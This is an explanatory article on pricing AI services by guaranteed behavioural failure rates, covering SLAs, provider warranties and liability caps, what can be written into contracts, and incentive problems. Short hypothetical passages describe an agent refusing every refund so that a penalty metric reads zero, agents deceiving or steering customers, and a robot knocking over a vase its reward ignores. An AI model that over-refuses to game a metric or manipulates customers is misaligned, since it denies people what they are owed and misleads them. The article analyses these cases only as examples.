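# Selling AI at different guaranteed failure rates, and who bears the risk

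## What would it mean to sell AI at different failure rates?

Selling AI at guaranteed failure rates is a proposal, mostly theoretical so far, to grade AI systems by how rarely they misbehave. A provider, the company that supplies the AI, would offer its system in several tiers, each with its own price and promised failure rate. The failure rate is the share of tasks, under stated conditions, in which the system does some defined thing it should not. A business could buy a cheap tier to sort its newsletters, or a more expensive one with a lower failure rate for an AI agent that pays its invoices. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step work with tools such as email or a payment account.

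The idea comes from cloud computing, where companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) rent out computers over the internet and promise in writing how much of the time those computers will work.

### How a cloud guarantee works

The promise is written into a service level agreement (SLA), the part of a contract that sets a measurable target and states what the customer gets if the provider misses it. Microservice API Patterns' *Service Level*, a reference page for software designers, gives the example of an invented payroll service. The provider first promises a response within 0.93 seconds. To make this testable, it specifies that the time is measured from when the request arrives at its endpoint until processing ends, which excludes travel time over the network. It then promises that 99% of requests will meet the target. If it falls short, customers who file a claim with dates and times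 get a 10% discount.

AWS's *Amazon Compute Service Level Agreement* (2022) has the same structure. For a single rented machine, AWS measures the minutes without any external connection in each monthly billing cycle. The target is 99.5% uptime, or 99.99% for customers who run machines in two or more separate zones at once. If uptime falls short, the customer can claim a service credit against future bills: 10% of the month's charge at first, 30% once uptime drops below 99%, and the whole charge below 95%. The agreement excludes outages that AWS could not reasonably control or that the customer caused. The credit is normally the only remedy, so a shop that loses a day's sales gets credit for part of its hosting bill but no compensation for the lost sales.

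Small differences in uptime percentages mean large differences in downtime. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so 99.5% uptime allows 216 minutes of downtime, 99.9% allows about 43 and 99.99% allows just over four. AWS's two targets are already somewhat like tiers, because the target for a customer who pays for machines in a second zone allows one-fiftieth as much downtime.

### From "is it running?" to "did it behave?"

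AI services also come with SLAs, which measure much the same thing. The *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023), which covers AWS's service for renting AI models, defines an error as a request that returns a 500 code, the standard signal of a server fault. A false answer therefore counts as uptime if the request doesn't return that code.

A guarantee of behavioural reliability (how rarely an AI system does something it should not) would change what the SLA measures, and most of its other terms would have to change too. In an outage, requests fail, the customer's logs record the failures, and the trouble stops when the servers come back. If an agent emails a client's file to the wrong address, the log shows a message successfully sent, and the email can't be unsent. Somebody has to review the output to decide whether it was a failure, and they may do so late. Tomašev, Franklin and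 Osindero (2026) warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework for handing work to agents, that errors can surface long after the buyer has marked a task complete. A claims deadline like the two billing cycles AWS allows for outages could easily expire before then.

Service credits also fit badly, because they scale with the customer's bill and the damage from a bad action doesn't. A request that costs a fraction of a cent can delete a database. The T54 research team, whose work Fortune (2026) reports, uses the term "guarantee gap" for the mismatch between safety techniques, which make failures less likely, and what users want before they hand over high-stakes work, which is something enforceable. The team argues that users who can't limit their losses sensibly keep AI to low-risk jobs.

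Even an accurate failure rate doesn't show which tasks an agent is likely to fail on, which a buyer would want to know. Suppose two agents each fail on one task in a thousand, but the first fails only on invoices in foreign currencies, while the second can fail on any task. The deployer (the business using the system) can make the first agent nearly safe by sending foreign invoices to a human, but has no similar option with the second.

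### A rate per what?

Uptime has an obvious unit, the minute. An agent's work has several candidates, and the choice between them can matter more than the number. Take an agent that needs 100 steps for a task, a step being one tool call, message or edit. If each step has a 0.1% chance of failure, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in the task is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{100}\approx 0.095,$$

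or about 9.5%. To hold the whole task to 0.1%, the provider would have to get failures down to roughly one step in 100,000. The table shows what the same "0.1%" would permit for a deployer that runs 1,000 such tasks a month.

| Unit of the 0.1% promise | What the promise permits |
|---|---|
| Per step | About 100 failed steps a month, spread over some 95 tasks |
| Per task | About one failed task a month |
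| Per month | One month with any failure in it every 83 years or so |

The first row assumes that failures are independent, which is convenient but probably false. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the general formula for the chance of a flawless run, $p^N$ for $N$ steps that each succeed with probability $p$. At 99% per step, that chance drops below one half at 69 steps. The paper treats this only as a baseline, since agents sometimes recover from an error and one error can cause others.

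In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a model similar to the formula. If an agent runs a constant risk of failure for every minute the task would take a human, its success rate halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount, the half-life. In 2026 Ord withdrew the constant rate and concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that data across tasks cannot establish even that, because pooling easy tasks with hard ones makes the risk appear to decline. The runs that last longest are disproportionately the easy ones.

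*APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests models on chains of dependent software requests, offers a more direct comparison. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed single segments 94.9% of the time on average, so if failures were independent, it would pass about 35% of 20-segment chains. It passed 72.7%. Part of that gap comes from the grading, which checks only the final result and the earlier steps that later ones depend on.

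These studies measure whether the agent finished the job, but a behavioural guarantee also has to cover what it did on the way. An agent that leaks a password at step 40 has still misbehaved, even if it recovers and completes the task perfectly. The risk over a whole task also depends on how failures at different steps are related. With an average failure rate of 0.1% per step, the chance of at least one failure in 100 steps can be as low as 0.1%, if one run in a thousand fails at every step, or as high as 10%, if no run contains more than one failure. The usual assumption that steps fail independently gives 9.5%, which is close to the worst case. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, gives some reason to expect failures to cluster, since runs tend either to go well or to derail catastrophically. A provider that has measured only single steps could therefore misjudge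 the failure rate for whole tasks by a factor of a hundred.

### Writing the promise down

*AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025), from the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology, is the most literal attempt to apply the SLA to agents. It lists qualities worth promising and provides a formal language for writing those promises. The list extends ISO/IEC 25010, the international standard that sorts software quality into nine characteristics. It adds sections on sustainability and on properties of the output, such as consistency and conciseness. It also places fairness under reliability, and autonomy (how much the agent needs to involve its user) under interaction. The metrics include the share of correct predictions, the smallest change to an input that alters the answer, and pass rates on tests for racism and sexism. Jouneaux and Cabot concede that some qualities, such as creativity,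 have no precise metric.

In the language, an SLA is a set of guarantee terms. Each term specifies the agent it covers, any preconditions, and one or more service level objectives, each of which compares a metric with a threshold. Two features account for the variability of AI. Every metric carries an uncertainty value, because the same agent can give different results on the same input. A drift metric detects changes in an agent's behaviour by subtracting the average over one time window from the average over the next.

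Jouneaux and Cabot's worked example promises that the average time to first token, the delay before the agent's reply begins, will stay under one second across the last ten messages. It sets the uncertainty to zero and records a confidence of 0.95 in whoever supplies the measurement. Any web service provider could make this kind of promise about speed. A clause about behaviour would use a different metric, such as the share of the last 10,000 graded tasks in which the agent sent money without approval, and require it to stay below 0.001. AgentSLA provides a format for such a clause, but the metric is still the hard part, and Jouneaux and Cabot acknowledge that users cannot yet define their own. Their software checks that a clause is well formed, but they leave monitoring the agent to future work. As they describe it, the language also has no place to specify what the provider owes after a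 breach.

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, come at the problem from service computing, the field that studies how software services find, use and pay for one another. They argue that an agent contract must specify how much uncertainty is tolerable, along with how to measure the coverage of checks and how to cap costs when an agent retries or delegates. They write the provider's task as an optimisation:

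$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[C]\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(L\le L_{\text{SLA}})\ge 1-\delta,\quad \mathbb{E}[Q]\ge Q_{\text{SLA}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy for directing the agent's work, $C$ its cost, $L$ the delay and $Q$ the probability of success. The provider looks for the cheapest policy that meets the promised delay with high probability and the promised success rate on average. Each value of $Q_{\text{SLA}}$ is a tier, and raising it never lowers the minimum cost. But because the success rate is constrained only on average, an agent can meet it even if a few runs go disastrously wrong. The paper's example of a realistic promise is more careful. An enterprise agent could not promise zero hallucinations (confident false statements), but it might promise that auditable evidence and a deterministic check will support any claim that affects financial reporting before anyone acts on it.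 This guarantees a procedure, which is easier to verify than a rate.

Other proposals address particular parts of the problem. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) sets out a behaviour contract with five parts: the context, the triggering input, the class of acceptable outcomes, the limits on the agent, and a procedure that grades each complete run as pass or fail. Counting failures per task requires such a verdict on every run. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) considers agents that satisfy their contracts only with some probability, and studies how reliability changes when several of them work together and their failures are not independent. In *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026), payment depends on a running audit against a service level that the provider has announced. The less often the audit denies payment to an honest provider, the more the buyer must budget.

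### What providers grade today

None of the tier lists that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and AWS publish for developers includes a behavioural failure rate. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists price, uptime and, for some models, speed. *New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API* (Loher and Hassan Harrirou, 2026) introduced two Google tiers, Flex and Priority. "Reliability" there means that Google will serve the request at peak load, although the description sounds like a behavioural guarantee. According to Google's *Gemini API optimization and inference*, Flex costs half the standard price because Google may drop its requests when traffic is heavy, and Priority costs 75% to 100% more than standard. Both tiers can use the same model. The tiers in Anthropic's *Service tiers* differ in availability and queueing, and those in AWS's *Service tiers for optimizing performance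 and cost* differ in reserved capacity, speed and price.

Paying for a more capable model is also different from paying for a guaranteed failure rate. OpenAI's prices range from $0.20 per million input tokens (the fragments of text by which providers bill) for GPT-6 Luna to $20 for GPT-6 Astra. The more expensive model may well make fewer mistakes, but OpenAI doesn't promise a failure rate for either. A subscription with a higher usage limit lets the customer run more tasks but doesn't make each task less likely to fail.

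Providers also sell product tiers that differ in how much the AI can do alone. *Delegation and Oversight* (Caro-Burnett, 2026) models a provider that sells products with different ceilings on autonomy and different tools for guiding the AI. Better tools reduce the expected error, so buyers of the higher tiers get more accurate work. But the provider in this model cannot fully observe how reliable its AI will be on a given task. If that is true of real providers, it helps explain why they sell features rather than failure rates.

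### The dispute over tiers

Tomašev and colleagues point out that verifying an agent's work takes time and computing power, a "reliability premium" that routine jobs may not justify. They suggest tiers, with low-cost delegation for low-stakes tasks and high-assurance delegation for critical ones. Under a single standard, either a business sorting newsletters would pay for reliability it doesn't need, or the service would be too unreliable to handle payments. Published failure rates would also let buyers compare providers' reliability, which they can now only guess at.

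The same authors warn that if assurance is expensive, safety could become a "luxury good", with poorer users left to rely on unverified work. Agents competing on price and speed would have reason to skip costly checks. The authors therefore want a minimum level of reliability for every user. They also want safety floors, meaning that no one could waive checks on such things as financial transactions and health data to save money.

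Defenders of tiering say it lets buyers pay for the care they need, while critics say it puts safety up for sale. They disagree most about third parties, people who are neither the provider nor the buyer. A company that picks a cheap tier to sort its own files mostly risks its own time. But when an insurer picks the same tier to screen claims, a person whose valid claim the agent rejects had no say in the choice and got none of the discount.

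## What do AI providers promise their customers now?

In their standard contracts, AI providers promise that the service will respond, and sometimes that it will respond quickly, but almost nothing about whether the response will be correct. Some large buyers have reportedly negotiated more, though the evidence comes mostly from firms that sell help with contracts.

### Service level agreements

commercetools, which makes software for online shops, has an SLA specifically for agents. In commercetools' *Standard Service Level Agreement for AI Agents*, the company commits to 99.0% availability, which allows just over seven hours of downtime in a 30-day month. An agent counts as available if it accepts a properly formed request and returns a response in the right format without a server error. Availability "does not cover output correctness, task success, or latency".

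The company also excludes faults and changes of behaviour in AI models from other companies, including the accuracy of their output. Even if the SLA covered correctness, it wouldn't cover failures that began in those models. The SLA doesn't apply to beta versions or free services, and it specifies no service credit for a missed target.

Under Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)*, last modified in May 2026, customers can claim 10% of the month's bill if uptime falls below 99.5%, 25% below 99% and 50% below 95%. Google counts downtime only when more than 5% of valid requests return server errors for at least five minutes in a row, so a service that steadily failed on 4% of requests all month would count as having 100% uptime.

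Customers who reserve capacity are also promised that the median speed will reach a target, such as 60 tokens per second for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 99% of five-minute intervals. If the provider breaks either promise, the customer's only remedy is a credit of up to half the month's bill for the service. The customer must claim it within 30 days and supply the logs.

### What the main contract disclaims

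An SLA accompanies a longer contract, which settles what happens when the service runs but the output is wrong. A promise about output quality would usually be a warranty, a contractual assurance that the product has some property. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, services and outputs come "as is", with no warranty that they are accurate, complete or error-free. The customer must decide where a human should review the output, and must tell its own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them.

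OpenAI's current Services Agreement for businesses took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which archives companies' terms. The clause in ConductAtlas' *No warranty that Services will meet Customer requirements* (2026) shows that OpenAI, too, doesn't guarantee accurate content, or even that it will correct defects. The May 2025 version of the agreement did contain one positive warranty, that the services would match their documentation in all material respects. Under that warranty, a customer has a claim if a documented feature doesn't work, but an ordinary wrong answer isn't a breach if the documentation gives no failure rate.

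Providers take the same approach to agents. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for supervising its agents and for the actions the agents take on their behalf, including purchases. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) likewise make the user responsible for every action, with a warning that actions may not "operate as you intended".

### How much a provider would pay

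Providers also cap their liability, limiting the total a customer can recover. Anthropic's consumer terms and OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) include such a cap for individuals. For businesses, ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026) reports that the current OpenAI agreement keeps the 12-month cap from the 2025 version.

| Terms | In force from | Cap on what the provider pays | Cover if someone sues over intellectual property in the output |
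|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, commercial | The customer's acceptance or first use | Fees from the previous 12 months | Yes, for paid use |
| OpenAI, business | 1 January 2026 | Fees from the previous 12 months | Yes, for API and Enterprise customers |
| Anthropic, consumer | 8 October 2025 | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | No |
| OpenAI, consumer | 1 January 2026 | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | No |

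Oddly, the caps give a free ChatGPT user a theoretical limit of $100, while a business that has spent $30 on Anthropic's API has a limit of $30.

Other terms may defeat a claim before the cap matters. Suppose a shop pays Anthropic $2,000 a month, and its agent cancels a batch of valid orders. The shop loses $200,000 in sales and spends $10,000 on staff to repair the records. Its cap is $24,000, but Anthropic's terms exclude lost revenue, so the shop can recover at most the $10,000. Even for that, it needs a legal ground for its claim, and the disclaimer of accuracy removes the obvious one. A higher cap wouldn't help this customer much without a warranty.

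OpenAI's business cap has exceptions. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes them: the cap doesn't apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or OpenAI's duties under its indemnities. (Some liability survives any contract, whatever its wording.)

### Protection that comes with payment

Paying customers already get more protection than free users through indemnities, which are promises to cover someone's costs if a third party sues them. Anthropic will defend a business against claims that its "paid use" of the service, or the resulting output, infringes someone's intellectual property. OpenAI gives similar cover to API customers and to buyers of ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare. Its clause on output doesn't name ChatGPT Business, even though the same Services Agreement governs that product. Neither company's liability cap applies to this cover, but both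 attach conditions. OpenAI, for instance, won't pay if the customer modified the output or switched off a relevant filter, and it excludes beta services.

Individuals get no such cover. Anthropic's consumer terms instead require users to indemnify Anthropic against claims that arise from their use of the service. OpenAI's consumer terms require such an indemnity only from businesses and organisations.

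Providers therefore already sell different levels of legal protection. According to IAPP's *Contracting around AI*, customers can also raise the caps on this protection by choosing a more expensive enterprise option. But these levels have little to do with how the AI behaves. An intellectual property indemnity doesn't help an insurer whose AI agent rejects a valid claim. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, if the claimant sued OpenAI over an application the insurer had built, the insurer would have to cover OpenAI's costs.

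One plausible reason providers treat infringement suits and wrong answers differently is that the suits are rare and customers, who can't inspect the training data, can do little to prevent them. Wrong answers are common, and providers can argue that customers are in a better position to catch them.

### How typical these terms are

The most cited evidence on the wider market is Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, an article from Stanford's CodeX centre. It uses data from TermScout, a company that rates contracts, to compare AI contracts with ordinary contracts for software as a service (SaaS), which customers rent online. Only 17% of the AI contracts warranted that the product would match its documentation, against 42% of the SaaS contracts. The share promising compliance with all applicable laws was also 17%, against 36% for SaaS. Only 33% of the AI contracts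 offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims, so Anthropic and OpenAI are more generous to their business customers than most of the sample.

These percentages are hard to weigh because Mack doesn't give the number of AI contracts. A result of 17% could mean 170 contracts in 1,000 or two in 12. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022), an earlier analysis of TermScout data, drew on 880 vendors' standard forms, 117 customers' forms and 289 negotiated agreements. It used the negotiated agreements to judge what the market accepts. Mack doesn't separate forms from negotiated deals, so the 17% may partly reflect vendors' opening offers.

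Mack also has a connection to the data, since TermScout's *Contract Clause Database* lists Mack as the company's chief executive. *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist* says TermScout leaves AI clauses out of its ratings because market practice hasn't settled. The low rate of warranties is consistent with the disclaimers in the providers' own terms, but the exact size of the gap is very uncertain.

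Another figure from the article has changed as people repeated it. Mack reported that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability, compared with 81% of SaaS vendors, but didn't give a typical cap. Loring and Sevener (2025), in *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze*, added that the caps often limit damages to monthly subscription fees, though later in the article they put the caps at annual fees or a modest multiple. Sneider (2026), in *AI Vendor Contract Negotiation*, cited Loring and Sevener's law firm as saying that 88% of vendors cap liability at a single month's fees.

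That last version is almost certainly wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI both use 12 months for businesses, and *AI insurance gap*, from another law firm, Honigman, gives 12 months as the norm. Mack's data show only that most AI vendors have a cap and are slightly more likely to have one than other software companies.

### What large buyers negotiate

A buyer with enough leverage can ask for different terms. In April 2026, the law firm Morgan Lewis reported in *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* that more deals now include performance benchmarks, accuracy thresholds and a duty to fix the system when its output falls short. The firm says vendors resist some of these terms, but the balance is slowly shifting toward buyers, at least where the AI does critical work. It doesn't count the deals or publish any of the thresholds, so its report is evidence that such promises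 exist but not that they are common.

Three months later, ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), a guide from a company that sells contract-review software, still listed accuracy warranties among the disputed clauses. It suggests a compromise in which the supplier warrants that the system will perform substantially in line with documented benchmarks, measured over a statistically significant sample. If performance falls well below them, for example by more than 10%, the buyer can ask the supplier to fix the problem. If the supplier doesn't do so within 30 days, the buyer can end that part of the service and get a refund.

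This is close to a behavioural SLA, but the 10% margin is much looser than it looks. If the benchmark is 98% accuracy, a 10% shortfall lowers accuracy to about 88%, so the failure rate could rise from 2% to nearly 12% before the buyer could act. If the benchmark were 99.9%, the clause would allow a failure rate of about 10%, 100 times the promised rate. The parties could avoid this by setting the margin on the failure rate instead of on accuracy.

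Buyers have a harder time getting vendors to agree to compensate them for losses than to commit to a benchmark. ThoughtRiver advises that "suppliers are not going to take liability for output yet". A guide in the National Law Review still recommends asking for an indemnity against biased or inaccurate output. If the vendor refuses, the buyer can use the refusal to press for error detection or human review.

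### Paying only for results

Providers can also make a promise through pricing by charging per result, so that the customer owes nothing for a failed task. They usually bill for tokens instead, which means they earn money from failed attempts and earn more when the agent retries. ThoughtRiver's draft for buyers comes close to pay-per-result pricing by requiring the supplier to redo work that misses the agreed accuracy standard or refund the fee.

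Suppose an agent handles 1,000 customer questions at $1 per resolved question. It resolves 980 correctly, passes 15 to a human, and answers five wrongly without anyone noticing at the time. The provider bills $985, which includes the five wrong answers, and forgoes $15 for the questions it passed on. If each wrong answer later costs the deployer $200, the deployer loses $1,000, more than the whole bill. Pay-per-result pricing gives the provider a reason to finish more tasks, but the provider forgoes only the price of the task when it fails, and forgoes nothing if the grader records the failure as a success.

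### Why bargaining power decides

Standard terms are cheap because the provider writes them once. Changing them for one customer takes work on both sides, and Morgan Lewis notes that accuracy thresholds in particular take a long time to create. If the drafting and testing cost $50,000, a business that spends $5,000 a year on the service wouldn't pay for them, and the provider would lose little by refusing to change its terms. A bank that spends $20 million a year could easily afford them, and could threaten to switch providers.

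As a result, what a provider promises can depend more on the size of the customer's account than on how dangerous the use is. A large retailer might get an accuracy warranty for product descriptions, while a small clinic that uses the same model to summarise patients' records has to accept the standard disclaimer.

In *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print*, Barry reports that Mark Khater of the University of Cambridge advises buyers to negotiate an accuracy warranty for their specific use, partial cover for losses from serious errors, and disclosure of known problems. Large financial institutions could demand all three, Barry writes, but most don't. Khater expects insurers to push buyers to demand these terms by asking them for evidence that the provider shares the risk.

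Even when a bank gets a warranty, other customers can't buy it. The terms are usually confidential, so a small deployer can't find out what failure rate the bank obtained or what the same rate would cost.

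## Which AI behaviour can be written into a contract?

Providers and deployers can write a behaviour into a contract if an outsider could later establish whether it happened. Many of an agent's actions, such as issuing a refund or deleting a file, meet that test, but many of its statements do not, and the reasons behind those statements almost never do.

### What a court would need

To enforce a guarantee, a court or arbitrator would need a definition of failure, a record of what the agent did, and a basis for deciding who caused the problem. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses the economists' term "non-contractible" for things the parties can't observe, or can observe but can't prove to whoever enforces the contract. For example, a shop's staff might all agree that its agent has become ruder since the last update, but have no evidence that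 would persuade an arbitrator.

The record has to include more than the agent's final message. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) want logs to link each task to the system's configuration, the information the agent retrieved, the tools it used, the permission checks, any human intervention and the outcome. The log must also include successful tasks, because a failure rate can't be calculated from failures alone. In their analysis of self-driving tests in California, companies rank differently by the number of times their cars left autonomous mode than by that number per mile driven.

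The cause of a failure can be harder to establish. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model that presents it as current, and a technician who follows it. The technician does the wrong thing even though no single part has obviously failed. Tracing the cause is even more difficult when agents hand work to other companies' agents. A2A, a protocol for such handovers, doesn't require an agent to reveal its plans, tools or instructions, which Xiong and colleagues say makes liability harder to assign.

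### From deleted files to deception

The table sorts some common worries by how well they would stand up in a dispute.

| Behaviour | Can the parties define failure? | Would a good log settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised refund or deletion | Yes, by listing what the agent may do | Usually |
| Wrong answer | Only with an agreed reference answer | Yes, once they have one |
| Subtle bias | Partly, as a gap between groups | Only across many cases |
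| Deception or manipulation | Poorly | Rarely |
| Rare catastrophe | Often | Often, but a refund couldn't make up for it |

Even the easy cases need careful wording. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on simulated customer service. It counts a cancellation or deletion as a violation only if the agent carries it out and the customer neither requested nor confirmed it. A refund is a violation if it exceeds what the customer paid. Someone with the log and the order history could apply either rule without knowing how the model works.

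A contract can count an answer as wrong only if there is a correct answer to compare it with. When Air Canada's chatbot told a customer they could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, the airline's own policy supplied the correct answer. Many questions have no such document to check against, and reference answers can be wrong too. Rabanser and colleagues used a customer service test called τ-bench, in which 24 of the 50 airline tasks contained errors such as faulty answer keys or ambiguous instructions. A provider facing a penalty would have good reason to challenge every answer key.

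Bias usually can't be seen in a single decision. An agent might approve 90% of refund requests from one group of customers and 87% from another, but that gap may exist because the groups bought different things. The parties could set a maximum gap, but they would have to agree on which groups to compare, which differences between customers to adjust for, and how to get the data.

Deception is even harder to write into a contract, because a false statement may just be a mistake. Pan and colleagues warn that the reasoning a model writes before it answers can be a justification produced after the fact, so it may not be good evidence of intent. A contract could instead require something observable. The template in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, for example, requires the agent to cite a policy rule or a timestamped record for every claim. This would catch invented facts, but not an agent that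 steers a customer away from a refund by citing only the rules against giving one.

### When one failure outweighs the rest

A failure rate treats every failure alike, whereas Pan and colleagues describe the severity of agents' failures as heavy-tailed: most do little harm and a few are catastrophic. They approximate risk as

$$R \approx P(\text{violation})\times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity}\mid\text{violation}].$$

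Suppose two agents have the same failure rate of 0.1%, each failing on 100 of 100,000 tasks. Each of the first agent's failures costs $20. The second agent has 99 failures like these, but its other failure deletes a customer database and costs $5 million. A $2,000 service credit would cover all of the first agent's failures but almost none of the second's losses, and no payment would undo a failure that killed someone.

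Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score so that a good average can't hide rare disasters. But their separate safety score still understates how much violations differ in severity. It gives a minor violation a weight of 0.25 and the most severe kind a weight of 1, so deleting a database counts only as much as four minor violations. An agent with 100 minor violations in 10,000 tasks scores 0.9975. If one of those violations were a deleted database instead, the score would fall only to 0.9974.

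For the worst outcomes, such as an agent deleting the database, a provider should probably promise that the agent has no permission to cause them, rather than promise a failure rate. An inspector can check the agent's permissions before anything goes wrong. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* takes this approach, using software outside the model to enforce prohibitions.

### Has reliability kept up with capability?

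Rabanser and colleagues, all at Princeton, offer the most developed attempt to measure what a behavioural guarantee might cover. They divide reliability into four dimensions, each with its own metrics:

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user rephrases the request.
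- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and whether it is less confident about the tasks it fails.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks a stated rule and how much harm results.

These dimensions don't measure how well the agent does the job. The score for consistent outcomes on one task is $(2\hat p-1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that handles a refund correctly on three of five attempts scores 0.04. An agent scores 1 if it gets every attempt right or every attempt wrong, so a guarantee of consistency alone would be worth very little.

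The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. Over those 24 months accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly, moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

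The overall score leaves out safety, where the results are better for anyone hoping to sell guarantees. The newest models broke the customer service rules much less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare. The behaviours that are easiest to put in a contract are therefore among those that have improved most. But wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. The results come from two benchmarks and don't include OpenAI's GPT-6 models, and another AI model judged the violations.

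Pan and colleagues add two dimensions for agents that act on the world, recoverability (whether someone can detect, stop or reverse a failure) and governability (whether people can audit and constrain the agent over time). Recoverability matters a lot for pricing a promise. If the deployer can cancel a mistaken refund within an hour, the mistake may cost almost nothing.

### What the contract leaves out

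No contract could list everything an agent should and shouldn't do. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what should happen in every situation. Oliver Hart, who developed the theory of incomplete contracts with Sanford Grossman and John Moore, asks who gets to decide in situations the contract doesn't cover.

*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but there are too many possible impurities to list in the contract. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the one that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine and more expensive to burn, and the contract allows it. The mine's owner can charge heavily for switching to low-ash coal, because the plant can't easily buy elsewhere. Hart calls this hold-up. It comes from the owner's residual control rights, the right to decide whatever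 the contract leaves open.

A deployer that builds its order system around one provider's agent is in much the same position. Suppose the contract limits unauthorised refunds, and then an update makes the agent's explanations to customers curt and confusing. The provider hasn't broken the contract and can charge extra to restore the old behaviour. The deployer could protect itself by keeping the ability to switch providers, like a plant built midway between several mines. It could also run a downloadable model on its own servers, which would let it control updates, but then no provider would guarantee the model's behaviour.

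Some gaps in contracts are deliberate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a party may not mention a problem because doing so would reveal something that makes the contract worth less. A provider's own tests may have exposed weaknesses that the deployer doesn't know to ask about.

Not all economists accept that unforeseen events make contracts incomplete. Maskin and Tirole argue in *Unforeseen contingencies and incomplete contracts* that the parties only need to specify the possible payoffs in advance and can fill in the physical details later, provided they don't renegotiate. Hart and Moore (1998) responded in *Foundations of incomplete contracts* with a model meant to give the theory of incomplete contracts a rigorous basis. Applied loosely to AI, Maskin and Tirole's argument suggests that the provider could promise to pay for any loss above $1,000 that the agent causes, however it happens,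 instead of promising particular behaviour. This would cover failures nobody had imagined, but the deployer would still have to prove the loss and its cause, and standard terms now exclude many such losses.

Courts can fill some gaps with implied terms. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example, a worker paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that the contract doesn't mention, expecting to be blamed for breaking it, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. A court might decide that the provider should pay for the vase, but only after the robot has broken it.

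### Paying for what is easy to measure

Even a well-measured promise can make the rest of the service worse. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several duties, only some of which their employer can measure. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, and factory workers paid by the piece may produce more at lower quality.

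In a simplified version of their model, a worker spends $t_1$ hours on a measured task and $t_2$ on an unmeasured one, and earns a bonus of $\alpha$ for each measured hour. The worker chooses the hours that maximise

$$\alpha t_1 - C(t_1+t_2),$$

where $C$ is the cost of the total effort. An hour costs the same on either task but earns a bonus on only one, so any bonus at all draws the worker's whole effort there. This is why a fixed wage can be better than performance pay even when good measures of some of the work exist.

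Suppose a provider pays a penalty for every unauthorised refund. It can avoid all penalties by making the agent refuse everyone. If 800 of 1,000 customers deserve a refund, all 800 are denied one, yet the measured failure rate is zero. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* suggests tracking avoidable abstentions, where the agent needlessly declines to act, alongside prohibited actions. This closes the loophole, but neither measure covers the accuracy or tone of the agent's explanations.

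Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis suggests other remedies. An employer can put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. Similarly, a deployer could have one agent talk to customers and another issue refunds, and seek a guarantee only for the second. An employer can also restrict what workers may do instead of rewarding them, just as a deployer can cap refunds in software. Finally, an employer can weaken the incentive, which is an argument for modest service credits. Such credits compensate the deployer poorly, but a large penalty would give the provider more reason to increase refusals.

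Private prison contractors typically have too strong an incentive to cut costs at the expense of quality, according to work by Hart and others summarised in *Popular information* (Ellingsen, Persson and Persson, 2016). An AI provider could likewise save money by reducing quality in areas its guarantee doesn't cover.

### Under what conditions?

A promised failure rate means little unless the contract states the conditions under which it holds. At a minimum, these are the inputs, the agent's permissions, its instructions and the model version.

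The inputs matter because an agent tested on simple refund requests may do badly on disputed ones, or on the same requests in another language. Rabanser and colleagues found that some models that handled broken tools well did badly when a user rephrased a request. Permissions determine which failures are possible. For example, an agent that can refund at most $50 can't lose $5,000 on one order. Instructions can also change the failure rate, and the deployer usually writes them.

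The provider usually controls the model version. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* warns that an update can improve average performance while making a particular failure more common. Its example is a release that raises accuracy from 86% to 91% but adds a 4% regression on a compliance rule, such as one against leaking personal data. Pan and colleagues conclude that any change to the model, instructions, tools or workflow requires retesting whatever it affects, because the earlier evidence may no longer apply.

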